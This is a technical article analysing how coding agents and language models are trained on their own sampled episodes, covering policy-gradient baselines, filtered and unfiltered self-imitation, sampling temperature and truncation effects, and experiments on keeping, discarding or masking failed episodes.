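Partial credit can have the same effect as adding 10 to every reward. If a failure typically earns 0.9, like the patch that passed nine tests out of ten, the mean rewards for investigating and submitting are 0.98 and 0.94, again a ratio of about 1.04. In this example, switching from a pass/fail reward to a more detailed one removes most of the effect of the weighting.

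Subtracting a constant strengthens the signal, up to a point. If the developer subtracts J, the average weight is zero and the formula for q⁺ divides by zero, so there is no target to fit. The loss also has no minimum, because training can always make the worse action even less likely. For this reason, methods that subtract a baseline usually take limited steps and draw fresh samples often.

### How a baseline uses the failures

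REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, samples actions from the current policy, multiplies each action's gradient by its reward, takes one step and samples again. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the unweighted gradients average to zero, but it does change the updates from individual samples. The table gives the push on z, the number that controls how often the agent investigates, for each possible outcome of one sample.

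| Outcome | Probability | Reward 0 or 1 | 10 added | 0.52 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates, succeeds | 0.24 | +0.70 | +7.70 | +0.34 |
| Investigates, fails | 0.06 | 0 | +7.00 | −0.36 |
| Submits, succeeds | 0.28 | −0.30 | −3.30 | −0.14 |
| Submits, fails | 0.42 | 0 | −3.00 | +0.16 |
| Average push | | +0.084 | +0.084 | +0.084 |
| Variance | | 0.136 | 24.0 | 0.044 |

With plain 0/1 rewards, failed episodes have no effect on the update. The agent is pushed towards submitting by 28% of samples and towards investigating by 24%. The average update still favours investigating, but only because investigating is the rarer action and so gets a larger push per sample.

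Subtracting a baseline of 0.52, the agent's average reward, gives each success a weight of 0.48 and each failure a weight of −0.52. Failed submissions, the most common outcome, now push the agent towards investigating. As a result, 66% of the samples push it in the right direction.

The baseline also cuts the variance by about two-thirds, so the same precision takes only about a third as many samples. Adding 10 to every reward means that the same precision takes almost 180 times as many samples as with plain 0/1 rewards. The gradient still contains the signal on average, but an estimate from a normal-sized batch would be mostly noise.

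Even with the baseline, investigations that fail through bad luck and submissions that succeed through good luck still push the agent the wrong way, and together they make up 34% of the samples. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that, with this kind of noise, a small enough learning rate makes expected progress non-negative. But the learning rate in its proof depends on the true mean rewards, which a developer doesn't know.

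### Baselines and early commitment

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that two baselines can give the same variance and behave very differently. Textbooks usually justify baselines by the reduction in variance, so that explanation is incomplete.

In the coding example, the variance is lowest with a baseline of 0.68. Baselines of 0 and 1.36 are equally far from this value, and both give a variance of 0.136. With a baseline of 0, a sample either makes the action just taken more likely or does nothing. With a baseline of 1.36, even a success has a negative weight (−0.36), so every sample makes the action just taken less likely. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour *committal* and the second *non-committal*. A committal agent tends to repeat whatever it happened to try early on, while a non-committal one keeps trying alternatives but may learn more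 slowly.

One experiment compared baselines on a choice among three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action less than 1% of the time. It used the *natural policy gradient*, which in this setting divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability. With the minimum-variance baseline, some of the 15 runs ended on a worse action. Some runs also failed when the baseline was 0.5 lower, but every run reached the best action when it was 0.5 higher, although both changes give the same variance. Every run also succeeded with the average reward as the baseline, even though that doesn't minimise the variance.

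A simpler test by Chung and colleagues comes closer to unfiltered copying. The agent chose between two actions, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. They set the baseline to −1, which is the same as adding 1 to both rewards, so training reinforced the bad action whenever the agent tried it, though only half as strongly as the good one. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the bad action, in order from the smallest step size to the largest.

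*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains why some methods get stuck permanently. It defines the *committal rate* as how quickly the total probability of all other actions would shrink if the agent kept sampling the same bad action. Under the plain policy gradient, that probability shrinks roughly like 1/t after t steps, which is slow enough that the agent is certain to try something else eventually. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, it shrinks exponentially, and there is a positive chance that the agent never tries anything else again.

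Mei and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Unless a method has outside information about which action is best, it can't both guarantee reaching that action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. They suggest this is one reason practical algorithms related to the natural gradient, such as PPO, give different results with different random seeds, and they show that running several copies and keeping the best one reduces the risk of missing the best action. Their analysis assumes positive rewards without noise, so it doesn't directly describe a coding agent whose good decisions sometimes fail.

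*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends the analysis to noisy rewards. With the average reward as a baseline, the natural gradient reaches the best action with probability 1, even though the variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. If the coding agent submitted 99% of the time, its average reward would be 0.404, almost equal to the 0.4 that submitting earns. The successes and failures of submitting would nearly cancel, and training would stop reinforcing it. Without a baseline, training would still reinforce every successful submission in full.

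### Refreshing the samples less often

Filtered self-imitation is closely related to REINFORCE, but it usually takes many gradient steps on each batch instead of one. Russo shows that the first step on a fresh batch of successes points in the same direction as the policy gradient and is larger by a factor of 1/J. After that step the policy has changed, and further steps on the old batch move it towards q⁺ instead.

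*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole range between the two. Its method, RE(S), freezes a copy of the policy, samples actions from it, takes S reward-weighted gradient steps and then replaces the frozen copy with the trained policy. When S is 1, the method is REINFORCE.

RE(S) provably converges to the best policy for any fixed S, provided that the number of refreshes keeps growing and the learning rate times the largest mean reward stays below 4. In the long run, the gap to the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of gradient steps for every S, and S affects only how long training takes to reach that stage. In a simulation with 100 actions and a fairly good starting policy, runs with larger S fell behind at first and then caught up.

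With a weak starting policy, on-policy training can do much worse. The problem needs at least three actions. Give the coding agent three options after the failing test:

| Option | Starting probability | Success rate | Change in score under REINFORCE | Probability after one full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failing test | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.006 | 0.023 |
| Patch the symptom | 0.30 | 0.7 | +0.082 | 0.492 |
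| Submit anyway | 0.69 | 0.3 | −0.088 | 0.485 |

REINFORCE changes each option's score in proportion to π(a)(μ(a) − J), where π(a) is the option's probability, μ(a) is its average reward, and J is the policy's average reward. Reading the test is the best option, but the agent rarely does it, so its score rises only a fourteenth as much as the score for patching. With small steps and exact gradients, the probability of patching reaches 99%, while the probability of reading the test falls from 1% to about 0.3%. The success rate then stays near 70% for a long time. The probability of reading the test eventually recovers, but slowly, because its gradient is proportional to that probability.

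A full refit multiplies each action's probability by μ(a)/J instead. Reading the test has the highest success rate, so its probability grows by the largest factor every round, however rare it is, and reaches 54% after ten rounds. The older samples help because they keep the target fixed. Once the probability of patching exceeds its target of 0.492, further steps on the same batch lower it, whereas REINFORCE would take a new sample and keep raising it.

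Wang and colleagues prove that RE(1) can need far more steps than RE(S). If there are K actions and the best one starts at probability x, the number of steps RE(1) needs grows at least as fast as 1/xᴷ⁻¹, while RE(S) with S of order 1/x needs only about (1/x) log(1/x). With three actions and x = 0.001, ignoring constant factors, RE(1) needs a million steps and RE(S) about 7,000. In simulations with 10 and 100 actions, RE(1) got stuck for a long time at the reward of the second-best action, while RE(512) steadily approached the reward of the best one.

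These results apply to single decisions with a separate score for each action, exact gradients and a positive mean reward for every action. Exact gradients matter a lot for rare actions, which a small batch usually misses. Wang and colleagues leave finite samples and realistic language-model training to future work.

Samples can also be too old. Training on last month's logs pulls an agent back toward its old behavior if it has since improved from investigating 30% of the time to 50%. Keeping only the successful episodes weakens this pull but doesn't remove it, because the agent investigated in only 46% of them.

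### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same limit in another way. The expected reward of a new policy π, estimated from samples of an old policy q, is the average of R × π/q. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Setting x = π/q gives

J(π) ≥ J(q) + E_q[R log(π/q)]

where E_q is the average over samples from q. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on π is the average of R log π, which is the quantity that filtered fine-tuning maximises when rewards are 0 or 1. Filtered fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The bound is exact when π = q and becomes looser as the policy moves away.

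In the coding example, the success rate and the bound both start at 0.52. The bound peaks at 0.550 when the agent investigates 46% of the time, where its success rate is 0.585. If it investigated 90% of the time, its success rate would be 0.76, but the bound would fall to 0.24. Fine-tuning on the old successes therefore stops at 46%, even though investigating more often would help. In Qin and Springenberg's own example, a policy picks evenly between an action that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. After training on its successes, it picks the better action only two-thirds of the time.

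Qin and Springenberg reweight each kept episode by how much more likely it has become under a recent version of the policy. With exact weights, the old samples give the same average update as fresh ones, and the example policy learns to choose the better action every time. The weights can become extremely large or small over long episodes, so in practice Qin and Springenberg limit them. They also warn that the method concentrates the policy on a single action, which is harmless only if that action is right.

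Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly released language model, reached 66.7% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after weighted fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference is three problems. A different model wrote the solutions, and the weights relied on a stand-in for that model's probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that trains on its own episodes.

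Their tests on simulated walking robots compare filtering with copying everything. The data came from an earlier reinforcement learning run and included its poor early attempts. Copying all of it scored 18.1 on the one-legged hopper and 26.0 on the two-legged walker, where 100 is roughly expert level. Copying only the best 10% of episodes scored 75.9 and 62.5. On a third robot, the half-cheetah, the score rose only from 36.6 to 40.6. However, these episodes came from many versions of a policy, so the filter could select better versions as well as better decisions, and it would have less to choose from in a batch from a single policy.

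### One reward for a whole episode

The examples so far have one decision and one reward, but a coding agent may take 50 steps before it learns whether it succeeded. Filtering then copies all 50 steps of a success, including a pointless search or a wrong edit that the agent later undid. A policy gradient with one baseline for the whole episode gives each step the same weight of +0.48. If the episode fails, each step gets −0.52, even though most of the steps may be sound, as in the failed runs that Slinko and colleagues checked by hand.

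With unlimited samples, each action's average weight would reflect its own effect on the success rate, because good steps appear more often in successful episodes than in failed ones. But a single step in a long episode usually has only a small effect. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the agent starts by choosing evenly between them, one exact round of filtering raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

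Detecting such a small difference also takes a lot of data. A developer needs about ten attempts with each action to separate success rates of 80% and 40% by two standard errors, but about 20,000 with each to separate 50.5% and 49.5%. In any realistic batch, the weight on such a step depends almost entirely on what happened elsewhere in the episode. If a step doesn't affect the outcome at all, filtering has the same effect on the agent's choices there as unfiltered copying, and those choices drift.

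A separate baseline for each step helps somewhat. Suppose the agent investigates, which raises its chance of success from 0.52 to 0.80, and then makes a bad edit that lowers it to 0.10, after which the episode fails. If the baseline is the chance of success just before each step, the investigation gets a weight of −0.52 and the edit gets −0.80. Training discourages the edit more strongly, but it still discourages the investigation.

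Crediting each step with the change in the chance of success would fix this. Investigating would get +0.28, the bad edit −0.70, and the steps after it −0.10, which add up to the −0.52 that the whole episode received. This requires a reliable estimate of the chance of success after every step, often from a history that the agent has reached only once. Masking harmful steps, as Slinko and colleagues do, is a less demanding alternative.

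## Experiments with one round of unfiltered copying

In theory, training a model on all of its own fresh samples leaves it unchanged on average. Two teams have tried this with large language models. Each sampled one set of answers from a model, then fine-tuned the same model on all of them, right or wrong. Thinking Machines' model became worse at following instructions. Zhang and colleagues at Apple altered the sampling settings and found that six models became better at programming. The altered settings probably account for most of that improvement, but the decline in Thinking Machines' model is harder to explain.

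### A chat model that got worse by copying itself

Thinking Machines ran into the problem while building an assistant to answer questions about the company's internal documents. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on those documents raised its score on such questions from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on IF-eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, from 85% to 45%. To protect this ability, the company mixed in chat data, which paired prompts from the public Tulu3 collection with Qwen3-8B's own answers. A mixture of 70% documents and 30% chat scored 79% on IF-eval. No mixture kept the original 85%, and even training on the chat data alone lowered the score.

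Training on the chat data alone is unfiltered copying, so the company tested it directly on the larger Qwen3-32B. It sampled answers to the Tulu3 prompts at temperature 1.0, with no other changes, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. IF-eval performance fell at every practical learning rate. Reducing the learning rate to zero over the run kept performance from falling indefinitely, but performance didn't recover before training ended.

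Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation. Any finite batch of answers differs a little from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the model slightly. The training answers then come from an older version of the model, so training becomes more and more off-policy, and errors build up over long answers. The post reports no runs with larger batches or fresh samples, which would test this hypothesis.

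The proposed process resembles the drift that Huang and colleagues proved for repeated copying, except that their model kept producing new samples, while here the original model produced all the training data. If the model drifts from its starting point, training on those samples pulls it back, just as training on last month's logs would pull back a coding agent that has since improved. With plenty of samples, this pull should balance the noise and keep the model near its starting point, especially at a smaller learning rate. This fits the finding that a falling learning rate limited the damage, but it doesn't explain why performance failed to recover, unless the learning rate fell too fast for the model to return.

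Other effects may have contributed, such as repeated passes over the same answers or the Adam optimiser's bias towards common tokens. Weight decay may have too, because it shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and the gradient does little to counteract this when its average is zero.

### Six models that got better at programming

Zhang and colleagues tested their six models on LiveCodeBench v6 before and after the training. This benchmark has 131 programming problems from February to May 2025, and each model made ten attempts per problem. The models labelled "Thinking" write out long reasoning before they answer.

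| Model | Temperature of training samples | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
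| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

The largest gains came on hard problems, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 18.3% to 33.6% at pass@1 and from 31.1% to 54.1% at pass@5. Pass@5 gained more than pass@1 for all four Qwen models, which would not be expected if training had only made them repeat the answers they already gave most often. For Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, pass@5 gained less than pass@1, and on an older set of 374 problems GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 fell from 83.4% to 82.1%.

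For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the gain of 12.9 points is about 17 problems out of 131. Zhang and colleagues searched for good temperatures on those same problems, which may inflate the result. On the older set, the model improved from 45.8% to 54.3%, or by about 32 problems, so the search can't explain the whole gain.

### How sampling settings can teach precision and variety

At some positions in a program, only one token is right. After `if n ==`, for example, the model has to produce a particular value, and any other value breaks the program. At other positions, several continuations would work. A function might open with a loop or a recursive call, each leading to a different solution. Zhang and colleagues call these two kinds of position *locks* and *forks*. When the model generates its answer (*decoding*), a low temperature reduces errors at locks but also reduces variety at forks, while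 a high temperature increases both. The same temperature applies at every position, so it has to be a compromise.

To make training data from Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they sampled at temperature 1.6 and then *truncated* the options. They kept only the 20 most likely tokens (a rule called top-k), and of these only the smallest group that held at least 80% of the probability (top-p). Suppose that at a lock the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest among 20 wrong ones. At a fork, it gives three workable tokens 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 and divides the rest among 50 wrong ones. Sampling with these settings changes the probabilities as follows:

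| Position and token | Model's probability | Probability in the training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lock, right token | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lock, wrong tokens together | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fork, first workable token | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| Fork, second workable token | 0.30 | 0.331 |
| Fork, third workable token | 0.15 | 0.214 |
| Fork, wrong tokens together | 0.05 | 0 |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the implied reward, which is 0 for every wrong token, 0.91 for the most common workable token, and 1.43 for the rarest. Training on these samples teaches the model to be precise at the lock and to vary its choices at the fork, without anyone running the programs. The information comes from the model's own ranking, in which the wrong tokens are already unlikely. If the model ranked the right token too low, truncation would remove that token too.

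The loss that Zhang and colleagues derive for a single position has the same two effects in it:

L = −log K + (1 − T)·H + T·D + constant

K is the total probability that the model in training gives to the kept tokens. H is a version of entropy computed over those tokens only, and D measures how far the model has moved from the original in how it distributes probability among them. Lowering the first term moves probability onto the kept tokens. When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so lowering the second term raises H and spreads probability more evenly among the kept tokens. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms are zero and D starts at zero, which matches the fact that plain copying produces no update on average.

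Changing only the decoding of the original model helped much less than fine-tuning. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the decoding temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried, and the fine-tuned model scored 11.8 points above the best of these. The fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-Thinking led by 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points.

A small simulation in the same paper illustrates why training can improve success more than adjusting decoding alone. To succeed, a run must choose correctly at one fork and three locks. Training on truncated samples raised the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%. With errors at the locks less likely, decoding could use a much higher temperature, which raised the chance of choosing the correct but less likely option at the fork. The best success rate rose from 8.3%, at a decoding temperature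 of 0.64, to 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.09.

The researchers built the conflict between locks and forks into this simulation, so it can show only that the mechanism is possible. Their measurements of Qwen3-30B-Instruct give the mechanism some support. After training, the model put more of its total probability on its top-ranked tokens, yet raising the decoding temperature made more alternatives available than it had before training.

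The advantage over decoding depends on truncating the training samples. Zhang and colleagues prove that without truncation, if the model fits its samples perfectly, the temperature used to draw the samples and the temperature used for decoding multiply. For example, a model trained on samples drawn at temperature 1.2 and then decoded at 1.0 behaves like the original model decoded at 1.2.

GPT-OSS-20B's training samples came from the original model at temperature 1.2 without truncation. In the evaluation, the original model decoded without truncation and the fine-tuned model decoded with it. If the fine-tuned model fit its training samples perfectly, it would be equivalent to the original model at temperature 1.2 with the same truncation, so some or all of its 5.3-point gain may come from decoding.

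### Gains from mostly unusable programs

To test whether the gains depended on good training programs, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the answers contained no code that a script could extract. Some began as sensible Python but became a jumble of languages after a dozen lines. Fine-tuning on all of the answers still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%, so the gain is unlikely to have come from correct programs.

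The 48.1% is the best result from 100 combinations of training checkpoint and decoding temperature, all tested on the same 131 problems. Sixty-two of the combinations beat the original model, so the improvement was not a single lucky result. But the gain depended on truncation during evaluation, and performance fell below the original model's at a decoding temperature of 1.3.

The training samples were drawn without truncation, so the multiplication rule applies here too. The best result used a decoding temperature of 0.9, so with a perfect fit, the trained model would match the original at a temperature of 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. A fair control would decode the original at 1.8 with the same top-p of 0.95. The paper's runs of the original model used its recommended top-p of 0.8, so they don't establish how much of the improvement came from training.

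### The run closest to plain copying

Zhang and colleagues also tried training temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on Qwen3-30B-Instruct without truncation. The run at 1.0 is plain copying, as in the Thinking Machines experiment, but with programming problems. These runs all used fewer training steps than the main experiments.

Results across the sweep depended mostly on the product of the training and decoding temperatures. A curve fitted to that product accounted for 75% of the variation and peaked at about 1.2. By this fit, the plain-copying run should do best when decoded at about 1.2, where in theory it should do no better than the original model at the same setting. No untruncated run matched the best truncated one, which reached 49.7%.

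The sweep gives no clear evidence that plain copying helps, because a run can beat the baseline through its decoding temperature even if training changed nothing. The baseline is the original model at its recommended settings, with a temperature of 0.7 and truncation. To isolate the effect of plain copying, the researchers would have to compare each run with the original model at the same decoding settings.

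### Which differences explain the disagreement

The sampling settings explain how Zhang and colleagues at Apple could improve a model without any correctness labels. Thinking Machines sampled at temperature 1.0 without alterations, so its training lacked that effect and should have left the model unchanged. The sampling settings therefore don't explain why its IF-eval score fell.

Decoding may account for some of that fall. The Apple team chose new decoding settings for its fine-tuned models, which can compensate when training makes a model's output probabilities too concentrated or too spread out. Thinking Machines reports no such adjustment. If copying had only changed how spread out its model's probabilities were, a different temperature might have restored part of the score.

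The two teams also measured different abilities, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. Zhang and colleagues report no test of instruction following, but they did test the models on tasks other than competition programming. The two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models stayed within about two points of their original scores on mathematics, general coding, code understanding and general knowledge. The smaller models changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by about ten points on two tests of code understanding.

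Llama shows the clearest sign of a side effect. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, and the researchers found that it often replied with a block of code instead of a number. It had just trained only on programming answers, and it carried their format over to mathematics. An instruction-following test might well catch this kind of mistake. But the Tulu3 prompts cover a broad range of chat, so a narrow choice of prompts can't explain the fall at Thinking Machines in the same way.

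Both teams used a single batch of samples from a frozen model, so that doesn't distinguish the experiments. At Apple, the instruct models trained for 2,500 steps of 32 examples each, or about eight passes over their 10,000 programs. If stale samples were enough to damage a model, the damage should have appeared in these runs, unless the gain from altered sampling hid it.

The learning rate might matter more. Thinking Machines used a rate chosen for teaching a model new documents, which may be too high for data the model already fits. Zhang and colleagues' rate peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶. One could test this directly by sampling one model both ways, fine-tuning it on each set of samples at the same learning rates, and comparing the IF-eval and LiveCodeBench scores.

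Most criticism of self-distillation has concerned other versions of it. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced two methods in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a reference solution. One method's reported gains on LiveCodeBench v6 came from training and testing on the same problems, and they did not carry over to unseen problems. Zhang and colleagues gave the model no extra information and drew their training problems from a separate collection, so this criticism doesn't directly apply to their result. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) examines whether filtering self-generated data before training would work better.

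### The same recipe on a coding agent's episodes

Both experiments used single answers, in which the model never sees the result of an action. In an episode, an early mistake changes every observation that follows. The improvement on competition problems and the decline on IF-eval therefore don't show whether copying 50 steps of a failed repair would help or harm an agent.

In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Apple recipe on whole episodes as a comparison for their own method. Qwen3.5-4B attempted each of 767 real software tasks twice, and they fine-tuned it on all the runs, including the failures. They sampled at temperature 1.0 without truncation, so the model was trained to copy its ordinary output, without the altered distribution that drives the gains in Apple's recipe.

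On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software tasks, the agent improved from 44.2% to 47.0%, a gain of 14 tasks. A version of GRPO, which unlike copying used test results as rewards, reached 48.0%. The gain from copying is weak evidence of improvement because it is so small, and GRPO's score moved by two points between its 40th and 90th updates. But the result is evidence against the idea that copying failed episodes must quickly ruin an agent.

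If the gain is real, the agent may simply have become more consistent. Training on a fixed set of runs can lower a model's entropy, much as a lower decoding temperature does. The agent worked at temperature 1.0 for up to 100 turns per task, and one stray token in a command can set it back. Running the original agent at a lower temperature would test this explanation.

The choice of tasks also makes the experiment easier than copying everything a deployed agent does. Light and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model had both succeeded and failed within three attempts, because GRPO needs that variation. This removes the tasks that the model almost never solves. A deployed agent's logs would include those tasks, and nearly all the episodes from them would be failures.

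## Experiments on what to do with failed episodes

A developer who knows which episodes failed can keep them in the training data, discard them, mask their bad steps so that training skips only those, or give them a negative weight so that the agent becomes less likely to repeat them. Most experiments that compare keeping, discarding and masking use episodes from a stronger teacher. Experiments on an agent's own episodes mostly test imitating the successes or giving the failures a negative weight.

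### Keeping, discarding or masking a teacher's failures

Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed episodes from a stronger teacher, taken from a public collection. They tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified, with seven attempts per task.

| Training episodes | Average success rate | Solved at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
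| None (original model) | 7.0% | not reported |
| Failures only | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successes and failures, bad steps masked in both | 29.4% | 41.2% |
| Failures only, bad steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successes only | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successes, plus failures with bad steps masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Slinko and colleagues report that, compared with training on an unmasked mixture of successes and failures, discarding the failures adds 2.4 points and masking their bad steps adds 3.7. Masking therefore beats discarding by only 1.3 points, or six to seven tasks. The mixture contained twice as many episodes as the success-only set, so its lower score isn't due to a shortage of data. It was also more favourable to keeping everything than the full collection would have been, because half its episodes were successes, compared with 39% in the full collection.

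Training on a teacher's failed episodes alone raised the success rate from 7.0% to 28.5%, averaged over three trained models. Adding 5,000 successes made no measurable difference. In a blog post, Slinko and colleagues explain that a student learns better reasoning and tool use from a teacher's episodes, including failed ones, and that filtering for success also steers it towards actions that solve the task. An agent that copies its own failures gets neither benefit, so we can't infer from these results what unfiltered self-imitation would do.

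Slinko and colleagues used a second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as a *critic* to find the bad steps. The critic first works out the shortest correct route to a fix, then labels each step good, unnecessary or harmful. Its input doesn't include whether the episode succeeded. Labelling the 5,000 failed episodes cost $660.

Training then leaves the harmful steps out of the loss but keeps them in the history. Suppose the coding agent edits the wrong file, notices the mistake three steps later and reverts the edit. Masking the wrong edit lets the student learn to notice and undo the mistake without learning to make it.

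On 444 hand-labelled steps, the critic identified only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. In the failed training episodes, it flagged 7% of steps. Masking therefore left many harmful steps in the training data, and a better critic might improve the result.

False alarms may also explain why masking the successes lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. The critic labels a departure from its predicted shortest route as harmful, but in a successful episode the detour may have been useful exploration. But some of the difference may be noise. Models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points on average, nearly as much as the 1.3-point advantage of masking over discarding. For failures alone, where Slinko and colleagues trained several models, masking added 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8).

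Masking the failures raised the average success rate, but the share of tasks solved at least once stayed at 45.8%. The student became more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

A simple rule can replace the critic. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which also trains on expert episodes, searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the actions that caused them, such as calls with invalid arguments. It makes an exception for errors that occur while the agent is reproducing a bug or running tests, because those errors often provide the information the agent needs. This masking improved performance by more than two points. The rule can't detect a valid command that edits the wrong file, but it doesn't require a model to judge the best route.

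The advantage of discarding failures varies with the data. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B mostly on episodes from GPT-4 models. The experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks.

| Treatment of the teacher's episodes | WebShop, 11,338 episodes | WebShop, 2,835 episodes | ScienceWorld, 2,120 episodes |
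|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Keep all, but label the failures | 37.2% | 40.4% | 54.0% |
| Copy successes only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |

On WebShop, four times as much data raised the student's success rate by nearly seven points when it copied only successful episodes, but did not raise it when the student copied every episode. GPT-4, the teacher, succeeded on 35.6% of the shopping tasks. A student that copies all of its teacher's episodes learns to fail about as often as the teacher, no matter how many episodes it copies. On the smaller WebShop set, filtering left only 1,045 successes, and the loss of data may have cancelled the gain in quality.

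Labelling the failures, so that the student learns to produce them only when asked for an incorrect episode, helped by at most one point.

### Bad habits in successful episodes

A success filter keeps any episode that passes the tests, however badly the agent behaved. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a small number of passing episodes with bad behavior can undo much of the benefit of training.

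Lauffer and colleagues had the student start each task and a teacher take over after a randomly chosen number of turns, up to 30, and finish it. This let the teacher demonstrate how to recover from situations that the student gets itself into. They kept only episodes that passed all the tests, and trained only on the teacher's steps.

Some of the successful episodes still contained long loops, in which the agent typically read through files piece by piece without doing anything else. Lauffer and colleagues removed an episode if it met either of these conditions:

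- The agent took the same action, with identical arguments, three times in a row.
- The agent used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row.

The filter removed 8.5% of the episodes for a student with 7 billion parameters and 3.6% for one with 32 billion. When trained on successful episodes with the loops left in, the larger student improved from 31.2% to 36.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 40.0% with the filter. The smaller student fell from 13.3% to 11% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark of the same kind, but reached 17% with the filter.

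Lauffer and colleagues suggest that a loop has a large effect on training because it contributes many nearly identical actions, which the model then overfits. But when they had a language model classify each failed run by its main problem, the results didn't show that the larger student had learned to loop. Runs that got stuck in a loop without submitting a patch made up about 7% of its failures when it was trained without the filter, and about 10% when it was trained with it. The loops in the training data lowered the student's success rate, but perhaps not because the student imitated them.

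Some models tend to repeat failed actions even without such training. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on histories that ended with a failed tool call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they wrote exactly the same call in 19% of cases after the failure, compared with none before it.

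Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked, to separate the effect of the message from that of the call's text. 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying text already in their history. Telling them not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the agent was back in the situation that had led to the call.

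Unfiltered self-imitation would further train an agent with this tendency on its own repeated calls. A success filter would keep the repeats in any episode that eventually passed. Masking a repeated call would stop the agent from training on it, but the call would remain in the history for the model to copy. Gumaan's models are far smaller than most coding agents, though, and the copying effect weakened as model size increased, so larger agents may be much less prone to it.

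### How discarding failures removes the hard tasks

If every attempt at a task fails, a success filter removes the task from training. Lan and colleagues saw this on WebShop, where GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks. They first trained a student model on those successes, then let it attempt the tasks and added its own successes to the training data over further rounds. About half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed remained unsolved.

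The unsolved tasks needed skills that rarely appeared in the successful episodes, such as clicking "Next" when the first page of results has nothing suitable, or going back to search again after opening an unsuitable product. The student often bought something unsuitable instead. GPT-4 tried "Next" in 16.8% of tasks, but many of those attempts failed for other reasons, so the filter discarded them.

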